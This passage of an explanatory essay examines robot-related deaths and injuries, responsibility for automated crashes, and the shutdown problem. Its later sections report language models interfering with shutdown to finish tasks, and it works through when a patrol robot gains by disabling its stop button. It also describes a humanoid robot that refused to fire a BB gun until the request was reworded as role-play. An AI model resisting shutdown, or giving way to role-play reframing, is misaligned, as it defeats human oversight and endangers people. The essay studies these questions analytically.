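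These are allegations rather than findings. A lawyer also has little reason to argue that a robot acted deliberately, since nobody can collect damages from a robot. But if the claims are correct, failed barriers explain how the robot reached her, whether or not it was looking for her.

### What the counts contain

Early official counts missed deaths. CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, called the 1984 case the first documented robot-related death in the United States, based on the information NIOSH had. Robert Williams had died in the same state five years earlier, and newspapers had reported the jury's award to his family.

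Layne later made a more systematic count for NIOSH and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. He used keywords to search the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a national register that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government records, and checked the results by hand. He then reread the descriptions of the confirmed cases to find out what kind of robot was involved, whether it was moving under its own power and whether anyone was doing maintenance.

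| Feature of the case | Deaths | Share of the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary robot | 34 | 83% |
| Robot struck the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| Description mentions maintenance | 24 | 59% |
| Description mentions a robotic arm | 19 | 46% |

The maintenance figure is probably too low. Descriptions from the first half of the period were often brief, and only 42% mentioned maintenance. In the second half, when the register allowed more space for detail, 73% did. When descriptions specified the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Workers doing these tasks are often within reach of a robot that has stopped only temporarily.

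The remaining nine deaths did not necessarily involve a robot hitting anyone. Layne's rules would also have counted a worker who fell from a height while repairing a robot. He found 41 deaths that involved a robot, so it is slightly wrong to say that robots killed 41 American workers in this period, even if "killed" implies no intent. He thought he had probably missed some deaths, because a description might use a word he had not searched for, such as "manipulator".

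NIOSH had published a higher figure of 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, also from a keyword search of the register. The later count covers two more years and is a third lower, so the difference must come from how people identified the cases. Layne does not discuss the earlier figure. His count is most likely lower because his manual review removed records that contained a keyword but did not describe a robot accident. For example, he excluded deaths where the word "robot" appeared only in a description of the victim's normal job.

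Manual review can make a difference as large as the gap between 61 and 41 deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, started with 2,399 injury claims that matched their keywords. Three reviewers read each claim and found that only 1,076, or 45%, involved a robot. For American deaths, 41 is therefore a better figure than 61, and it should be treated as a minimum.

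The number of deaths stayed fairly level, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to about 400,000 in 2017. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, but Layne did not calculate a rate, and the worldwide figure is a poor substitute for the number of robots in American workplaces.

In records from other countries, robot accidents also cluster around repairs and other work close to the machine. Sanderson and colleagues cite 36 robot injuries in Sweden, 15 of which happened while somebody was repairing, programming or setting up a robot. *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2012) found that the most common cause of robot accidents in Japan was people entering the working area for maintenance or inspection.

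### Newer injury data

The Ohio study, the largest collection of robot injury claims so far, describes much more ordinary harm than the death records do. About 85% of the claims involved only medical costs and no more than a week off work. The most common diagnoses were open wounds and bruises. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries. Overexertion and similar strains, such as from lifting a robot part or repeatedly loading a machine, caused another 21%, and falls, slips and trips caused 11%.

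In 202 of the 1,076 claims, the robot had no power. For instance, people strained their backs moving it or walked into it. An unpowered robot cannot attack anyone, so the total is not a count of robot attacks. The robot did have power in 522 claims, but the brief descriptions don't always show that it hit the worker.

Suresh and colleagues classify about three-quarters of the claims as involving robots in "collaborative" work. The label probably describes people working closely with robots of any kind, so the figure is weak evidence that the newer arms designed to share a space with people are the main source of injury. The category includes ordinary jobs such as welding, assembly and material handling, and the data begin in 2001, before such arms were common.

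Claims in the Ohio data fell by 51% over the 20 years. The researchers suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible but unproven. They had no reliable count of workers, so they could not calculate a rate, and the figures leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. They also cite an analysis of American severe-injury reports that found 77 robot-related incidents between 2015 and 2022. Neither the Ohio data nor those reports cover the humanoids that have come into use since.

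### The "attack" at Tesla, and surgical robots

In December 2023, news outlets reported that a robot had "attacked" an engineer at Tesla's factory near Austin, Texas, in 2021. According to these reports, the engineer was working on the software of robots that cut car parts from aluminium. Somebody had switched off two of the three robots in the area but left the third running by mistake. It continued its normal movements, pinned him and dug its metal claws into his back and arm.

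Tesla's injury report to the local authorities confirms that a robot injured an engineer, but not that it attacked. The report lists an open wound and no time off work. Even the press accounts attribute the injury to a robot that people thought they had switched off. Elon Musk complained that the coverage implied a connection with Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, when the machine was an ordinary industrial arm. The circumstances closely resemble those of the maintenance deaths in Layne's study.

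Records of harm involving surgical robots are different because a surgeon controls these robots from a console. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) examines 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

The malfunctions included burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into patients, electrical instruments sparking, and instruments moving when the surgeon had not intended it. But a report of harm does not establish that the robot caused it, since patients also die from their illness or from the risks of the operation itself. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its data end in 2013, but it shows that unintended movement also occurs in machines whose purpose comes entirely from a human operator.

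### How much the missing information matters

The absence of hostile robots from injury statistics is weak evidence that no robot has been hostile, because the records have no category for a robot's intent. The federal coding system that Suresh and colleagues used has one category for violence and other injuries by persons or animals, and another for contact with objects and equipment. If a robot deliberately hit someone, the injury would go into the second category, just as an accidental one would. Schoonover and colleagues also found that worker injury data lacked detailed information on how incidents happened.

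The concentration of deaths during maintenance doesn't settle whether they were accidents either. A fixed arm can only reach people who come close to it, and in most factories those are the people who repair it, so the victims of hostile arms would also be mostly maintenance workers.

How the machines worked is better evidence. A robot can aim at a person only if its movement depends in some way on where that person is. The die-casting robot had a 27-step program for moving castings. According to the investigators' description, its safeguards were a rail, a gate and a pole, none of which could have given the robot information about where a man was standing once he was inside. An engineer could have tested whether the man's presence caused the movement by running the same cycle with nobody there. If the back of the robot swung past the pole in the same way, his presence was not the cause.

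This test also answers the reasonable objection that investigators who expect an accident may never look for anything else. They may well not have considered hostility, but their conclusion doesn't depend on assuming there was none. They described the program, the path and the layout of the machines well enough for someone with a different theory to check. Anyone arguing for hostility would need to identify a part of the robot that could both detect the man and direct the movement at him, and the description includes no such part.

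The same reasoning applies to robots that left their programmed paths. A faulty valve can make an arm jump up when somebody shuts off the hydraulic pressure. The operators did not want this movement, but it would be the same in an empty room, because the valve has no information about people.

Many individual cases are less certain than the die-casting death. Eleven of the 41 descriptions in Layne's study do not specify the type of robot, and the others are much shorter than a full investigation report. But Layne judged that most of the incidents involved traditional industrial robots, and general knowledge of how those machines work makes up for much of the missing detail. A robot arm that repeats stored positions can't be hostile towards a worker, however the worker died. The record is therefore strong evidence against hostility in these machines, even though nobody was recording intent.

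The argument is much weaker for a robot whose control system does represent people. Layne's data end in 2017 and the Ohio data in 2020, before companies began using large language models to choose robots' actions. The two studies probably include no robots controlled this way, so they provide no evidence about whether such a robot would resist an order to stop.

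## The view that people are responsible: misuse, remote control and blame

People's choices can cause harm that nobody intended, as when a factory owner leaves a gap in a fence or an employer gives one person a job that used to take two. Those who hold people responsible for robot incidents usually agree that the robots had no intentions toward their victims, but they object that calling an incident an "accident" can end an inquiry too early. After the Volkswagen death in 2015, for instance, one could accept that the robot had no intentions and still ask why it could move while a man was installing it.

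Calling the same event a rebellion hides these choices more completely, because blaming the robot makes it seem unnecessary to ask who approved the fence. The term is even less accurate when a person deliberately used the robot to cause harm.

### Who answers for what a machine does

The people who make or operate a machine are normally held responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this rule does not work for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do. He thought it wrong to hold people responsible for behaviour they could not predict. He therefore thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for some harms in the traditional sense.

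The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers did not choose the target, and they may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commander could not predict the choice. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought fighting a war justly requires somebody to be accountable for the deaths, so he concluded it would be wrong to use such weapons.

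The main reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not predict the outcome. *responsibility gaps-A*, a set of unsigned notes on AI ethics, applies this to a commander who knows that a killer robot could commit a war crime. Deploying it could make the commander at least partly responsible. Similarly, a driver who shuts her eyes on a motorway cannot predict which car she will hit, but nobody would excuse her for that reason. The reply is convincing when people knew of the danger in general terms. It is weaker when a machine does something that no reasonable tester would have looked for. It may also show only that somebody was reckless, which is a lesser charge than murder.

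Someone injured by a defective product can also often recover money from the manufacturer without proving intent. But in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the American law professor Ryan Calo pointed out that liability often depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm. A robot that behaves in useful but unpredictable ways could therefore leave victims without anyone the law recognises as the perpetrator. His earlier article *Open Robotics* (2011) dealt with the opposite risk, that the maker of a general-purpose robot might have to pay for whatever its buyers did with it. He proposed giving such makers limited immunity, comparable to the protection American law gives gun manufacturers and websites.

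Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, was more concerned with blame that falls on the wrong person. She studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, she compares the operator's role to that of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame. An Observer column on the blog Memex applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car. Elish chose prominent cases, so her work shows that blame can shift in this way but not how often it does.

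### The Uber test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

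Unlike the arms in the factory deaths, this machine had sensor data on the person it hit. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
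| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, at times unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

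At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. The car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and had about 22.3 metres left. A rough calculation of the steady deceleration needed to stop in that distance gives

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22.3} \approx 8.4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². It had also programmed the system to delay braking for one second in an emergency like this, while the system checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had worried about false alarms causing unnecessary violent manoeuvres. The operator received no signal that the delay had begun.

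When that second ended, the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed not to do so if hard braking would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Instead, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Other decisions had removed the backups. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one about five months before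 the crash. It rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and a television programme was streaming to her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight among the contributing factors. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers disputed part of this, saying that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on another phone on the passenger seat.

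Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in an Arizona law journal, notes that the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, while Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's argument partly fits this outcome. Vasquez, the person nearest the crash, took all the criminal blame for failing at a task that people do badly. Research on automation consistently finds that operators stop watching a system closely when it rarely fails, and she had completed this route 73 times. But someone in a moral crumple zone has little control over what happens, whereas Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road.

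Matthias's gap fits this case less well. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong classifications, but people wrote the rules that made the sequence deadly, and anyone testing cars in a city should expect pedestrians to cross mid-block. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that the event "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. It was still an accident in the sense that nobody intended the harm.

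The same data help show whether the car was hostile. Its movements depended on where the system located Herzberg, so the argument that clears a factory arm with no way of detecting people does not apply. But whenever the system treated her as an obstacle, it planned to go around her or slow down, whereas a car aiming at her would have steered toward her.

### The Cruise robotaxi, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She was injured but survived. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* calls the taxi "rogue", a word that suggests it had escaped somebody's control.

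The technical findings in the same article describe more ordinary failures. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision and that it slowed slightly just before hitting the woman. The taxi then failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position. Because of these three errors, it kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

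The taxi dragged her while attempting to pull over. Moving out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but dangerous if somebody is under the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would normally stop and look. The people who designed the taxi's response to a crash had to decide how much certainty to require that nobody was there before it moved again.

Cruise acknowledges that California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. The department said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. According to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), Cruise said it had tried to send the full 45-second video but connection problems cut it short. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives, according to Axios'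 *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Much of this comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024) explains that the published document combines Exponent's 86-page technical analysis with a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on who knew what and whom they told. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report documents internal discussions at Cruise at length but none at General Motors. The investigation is therefore better evidence about the taxi and Cruise's staff than about the parent company.

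The vehicle had no safety driver to blame, and the consequences reached the company's leadership. One case cannot show that removing the driver generally has this effect, but it suggests that who gets blamed depends partly on who is nearby.

### The South African gun, 2007

On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training centre. MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* and The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) both raised the possibility of a software glitch. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeated a newspaper account that the computerised gun swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells while an officer risked her life trying to stop it.

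The defence minister's account to parliament made the accident sound less like a machine's rebellion. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, Lekota (2007) said eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. The crews had set them to manual, a mode in which soldiers aim the gun and clamp the barrel in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew started firing again, it swung all the way to the left, towards the other crews, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second.

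If the gun was in manual mode, no program was choosing its targets, and the gun barely qualifies as a robot under ISO's definition, which requires some autonomy. Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, made much the same point within days, saying that it was "not a robot gone out of control" (quoted in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says*, 2007).

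A military board of inquiry traced the swing to a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive, Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota*. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. According to the minister, a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it or explained how to maintain or correct the part.

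*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the inquiry and the police also ruled out software faults and human negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence IT company, disagreed about the negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted end-stops, the barriers that keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc. He considered them a standard precaution. Young also told ITWeb that he had seen a gun of this type go out of control several times during trials, and that the original manufacturer had reportedly warned against making it fully automatic. That warning matters less if the gun was in manual mode, but the point about end-stops applies in any mode.

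The evidence for a mechanical failure is fairly good, since the inspectors found the same damage in other guns. The finding that nobody was negligent is less secure, because one gun in five had sheared pins and routine maintenance had missed this common fault. However, the army may not have known to look for it without a warning from the manufacturer. The public also learned of the findings mainly through the minister responsible for the army. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) describes an opposition party demanding the full report, and Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* records the same demand under a later minister.

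### Misuse: the humanoid and the BB gun

Nobody in these three cases wanted the machine to hurt anyone, but misuse also includes cases where somebody asks it to. In late 2025, the YouTube channel InsideAI published a video in which a presenter gave a humanoid robot a BB gun, which fires small pellets. A chatbot supplied the robot's side of the conversation. The robot refused to shoot the presenter, citing its safety rules. He then asked it to play a robot that wanted to shoot him, and it fired and hit him in the chest.

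An edited entertainment video is weak evidence about how a robot works. This one does not show which program turned the chatbot's reply into a pull of the trigger, or whether somebody off camera was controlling the arm. Even if everything happened as it appears, the robot refused at first and then did what a person asked when he reworded the request, which is close to the opposite of rebellion. It is harder to determine whether the language model adopted harm as its aim or merely continued a piece of fiction, and the video cannot show which.

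The demonstration is more useful as a warning about design. If the model's refusal was the only safeguard, anything that changed its answer could make the gun fire. Engineers could have made the program that executes the model's output reject any command to pull a trigger. In controlled tests, researchers have also taken over robots or prompted them to carry out harmful acts.

Responsibility would depend on who made the request. The presenter set up the stunt and was its only target. If the pellet had hit a passer-by, the presenter would have been the obvious person to sue, and Calo's proposed immunity might have protected the robot's manufacturer. But if a child got the same result from a household robot during a game of make-believe, a court could reasonably treat the shot as the result of a defective product, because a company selling robots to families should expect children to play pretend.

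### Hidden operators

A remotely controlled robot can seem to have purposes of its own because the person controlling it has purposes. If Buckley is right about the hidden assistant, Alpha's audiences were misled in this way in the 1930s. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely helped control humanoid robots that served drinks and talked with guests, and many who watched did not realise this at first.

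When a teleoperated robot appears to attack someone, the operator might have meant to hit the person, moved clumsily or reacted to delayed video. The robot's software might also have overridden the operator, for example to keep the robot balanced. Only a deliberate blow by the operator would involve hostility, and the hostility would be the operator's rather than the robot's.

The best way to distinguish operator control from malfunction is to compare the operator's commands with the robot's movements. Suppose a humanoid kicks a bystander. If the log shows a command to swing that leg a fraction of a second before the kick, the operator caused it, and investigators can ask whether it was deliberate. If the operator had commanded the robot to stand still, they would next check the balance controller. Without a log, a hidden operator is only a possibility, and proposing one for every strange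 video, with no evidence of a control link, is as speculative as proposing a rebellion.

Companies' claims about remote control also need checking. A company may prefer to hide its operators before an incident, because a robot that seems to act on its own impresses customers and investors. After an incident, it may be tempted to blame an operator, since a human mistake damages the product less than a software fault would. Elish describes this pattern, and an operator whom the public never knew about would find it hard to dispute the blame.

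### Responsibility and the machine's aims

Finding the responsible person does not settle what the machine was trying to do. If a dog bites a postman, its owner may have to pay for leaving the gate open, but whether the dog was attacking, playing or frightened depends on facts about the dog. Similarly, the relevant evidence for whether the Uber car was aiming at Herzberg is the record of how it classified her and what it planned to do, not Vasquez's guilty plea. That record would have been the same if prosecutors had charged the company or nobody.

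For simple machines, the question of who is responsible rarely conflicts with the question of why the machine acted as it did, because a broken pin or a stored program explains the action without any aim on the machine's part. When a language model chooses the actions, answering the first question may not answer the second. The owner of the warehouse robot that blocked a stop order would be responsible for putting it to work among people, but naming the owner would not explain why the model blocked the order, or whether it would do so again.

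## The view that a machine can resist people without hostility

The warehouse robot could have blocked the stop order because its goal was to deliver every bin, and it couldn't deliver any while stopped. AI researchers worked out this explanation years before companies began putting language models in charge of robots. For the explanation to hold, a machine must pursue a goal and be able to represent what would keep it from reaching that goal, but it doesn't have to feel anger or fear or want to live.

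### Why a chess robot would avoid the off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. He claimed that unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off, even though nobody had programmed it to resist.

In a talk that year, published as *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers have built the system. If someone turns the chess robot off, it plays no more chess. That outcome scores very badly by the robot's own standard, so the robot will act to prevent it. Omohundro (2016) later restated the argument in a post called *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

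Omohundro also told his audience that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison is memorable but unhelpful, because it gives the robot a personality, and the argument doesn't depend on one.

Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more generally in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, would help an agent reach almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent that places no value on its own survival may still protect itself because it has to keep operating to achieve its goal. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but few people would call this a drive.

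Bostrom also points out that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular body. Similarly, if the warehouse robot's goal was for the bins to arrive, and a second robot could bring them, stopping the first robot would barely hinder that goal. Whether a machine has reason to resist therefore depends on exactly what its goal is and whether others can achieve it.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's short form of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", but also explains why it doesn't apply to many machines. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, almost certainly has no information about the people who could switch it off and no means of stopping them, so it shuts down whenever they want it to, however strongly it is built to win. The same is true of a factory arm that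 repeats stored positions.

This kind of resistance could still hurt people, as in Tucker Hamilton's hypothetical drone story. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it could use your atoms for something else.

### A patrol and a stop button

Suppose a robot's goal gives a finished patrol a value of 1 and an unfinished one a value of 0. There is a probability of 0.5 that somebody will press the stop button before the patrol ends. The robot can make sure that the button has no effect, at a cost *c* in time and battery power. Its two options are worth

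$$\text{leave the button alone: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{prevent the stop: } 1 - c$$

Preventing the stop has the higher expected value for the robot whenever *c* is less than 0.5. If *c* is 0.1, for instance, the expected value is 0.9 if the robot prevents the stop and 0.5 if it leaves the button alone. If the probability of a press were 0.01, prevention would have the higher expected value only if *c* were less than 0.01.

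This calculation assigns no value to survival. If the robot has already finished its patrol, it keeps the value of 1 whether or not anyone presses the button, so preventing the press would only lose it *c*. The argument therefore implies that the robot will resist during a task but not after it, whereas a machine that valued its own existence would resist at both times. Researchers have since tested this prediction on language models.

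The designers could also make the robot value obedience by subtracting a penalty *d* whenever it interferes with the button. Prevention is then worth 1 − *c* − *d*, so the robot gains from it only if *c* and *d* add up to less than 0.5. A penalty of 0.5 or more removes the robot's incentive to interfere, even when *c* is zero.

But the penalty has to increase with the value of the task. If the patrol were worth 10, leaving the button alone would be worth 5, and a penalty of 0.5 would no longer be enough. A robot that lets people stop it during minor tasks might therefore resist during an important one, unless obeying takes priority however much the task is worth.

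Rewarding the robot for being stopped creates a different problem. If a pressed button gives it a value *v*, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 + 0.5*v*, so a reward of exactly 1 removes any reason to prevent the stop. If the designers set the reward a little too high, at 1.4, the robot does better when stopped than when it finishes. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1.2, so the robot gains if it can get somebody to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving, while giving up less than 0.2 in value.

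### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proved a general version of this dilemma. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His First Theorem is that, under certain conditions, an agent that can try to influence whether the button is pressed will do so if it prefers either outcome.

Two further theorems show why this is hard to avoid. The first is that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The second is that an agent patient enough to be useful will give something up now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Patience here means giving weight to distant results, which buyers would want in a robot with a long job to do.

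Most of the theorem's conditions are standard assumptions about consistent choice. For example, the agent's preference between two options can't depend on what else is available. The most important condition for robots is that the agent cares only about the results of its choice, not about whether it tampered with the button. In the patrol example, this rules out the penalty *d* but allows the reward *v*, so the designers have to balance the two outcomes exactly.

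Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for engineers. To be sure that an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button, they must build one that violates at least one of the conditions. He reviewed the conditions briefly and found none that was clearly both feasible to train away and helpful to remove. He adds that readers who object to saying a machine "wants" something can read it as "acts like it wants". The theorems don't show that any existing robot meets the conditions.

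### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have concluded too much from these arguments. His *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) mainly addresses a more dramatic claim, that it would be hard to build capable AI systems that can be shut down when they are about to cause an existential catastrophe. He expects his side of the debate to accept that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. Several of his objections also apply to ordinary robots.

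An agent can have more than one goal, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. In that case, staying switched on may help with the patrol without serving the agent's goals as a whole, as in the version of the patrol example that includes the penalty.

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out how a request to shut down can change an agent's preferences. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than leave it, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it and does. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once asked.

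A request to stop also carries information, because the people making it may have seen a danger that the robot missed. Suppose the request leads the patrol robot to estimate a 60% chance that carrying on would injure someone, which it values at −1, and a 40% chance that the patrol would end safely, which it values at 1. Carrying on is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while stopping is worth 0, so the robot should stop even if it could disable the button without penalty. This holds only if injuries lower the robot's score. If it were scored only on finished patrols, it would lose nothing by injuring someone, and the request wouldn't change its choice.

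Thornley argued that it would be difficult to train agents not to tamper with their buttons. Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise ignore people's wishes, and that a system would have to ignore them to an extraordinary degree to cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning. This is a good answer about catastrophes, but it helps less with the warehouse robot, which would only have to disregard an order slightly to deliver two more bins.

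Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár give another formal argument, which counts the sets of values a trained system might have. Training shapes how a system behaves in familiar situations, and they assume that every set of values consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. In a new situation that offers one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, few of those sets of values favour shutting down. Thorstad thinks the assumption is wrong because trained systems generalise. Someone who has learned not to steal, for example, does not need to be taught separately not to steal an unattended albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues on related grounds, arguing that what most possible goals would favour tells us little about what an agent with particular goals will do.

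Thorstad also warns that guarding against a problem that may be small can make machines less effective. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained simple simulated agents to be neutral about how long they run. In Thorstad's example, such an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. It presses the button only some of the time, even when the delay would let it collect many more coins. A patrol robot trained this way might pass up a chance to recharge.

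Thornley and Thorstad mostly disagree about what artificial agents will be like. A robot will stop when asked if it gives enough weight to obeying people. Otherwise, it may have a reason to resist. Mathematics can't determine how much weight a real system gives to obedience, but experiments can provide some evidence.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown warning

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the largest experiment, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. The same research group later tested the robot dog, but this experiment involved no robot. Each model worked on a computer, solving a series of maths problems that it had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a trial as resistance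 if the model interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

In Thorstad's account of the results, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told clearly to allow the shutdown even with its task unfinished, and in 2% when told that this took priority over "literally any other instruction."

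Schlatter and colleagues' most quoted figure is that some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. This figure probably comes from trials where the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's message. The researchers were surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often there, and 97% is well above the 72% that Grok 4 reached when the instruction was in the user's message. The instruction's placement matters for robots because a manufacturer would probably put a rule about stopping in the system prompt.

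The Live Science article *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* suggested that chatbots might be developing a "survival drive", whereas the paper's title attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* called it worrying that stronger wording lowered resistance but often did not eliminate it. That is accurate, but a reader could easily miss the size of the reduction, which for Grok 4 was from around 90% to 2%.

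### Were the instructions simply unclear?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded to the first reports of these experiments by varying the instructions in a similar environment. They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a trial as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
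|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a message announces one | 84% |
| Put shutdown before everything else, and comply by making the next request | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The original instructions, but with the shutdown after the task | 100% |

A model also counted as non-compliant if it tried to hand in its answers early or simply looked around first, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of trials. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini likewise made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 trials with the clearer instructions. Even 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

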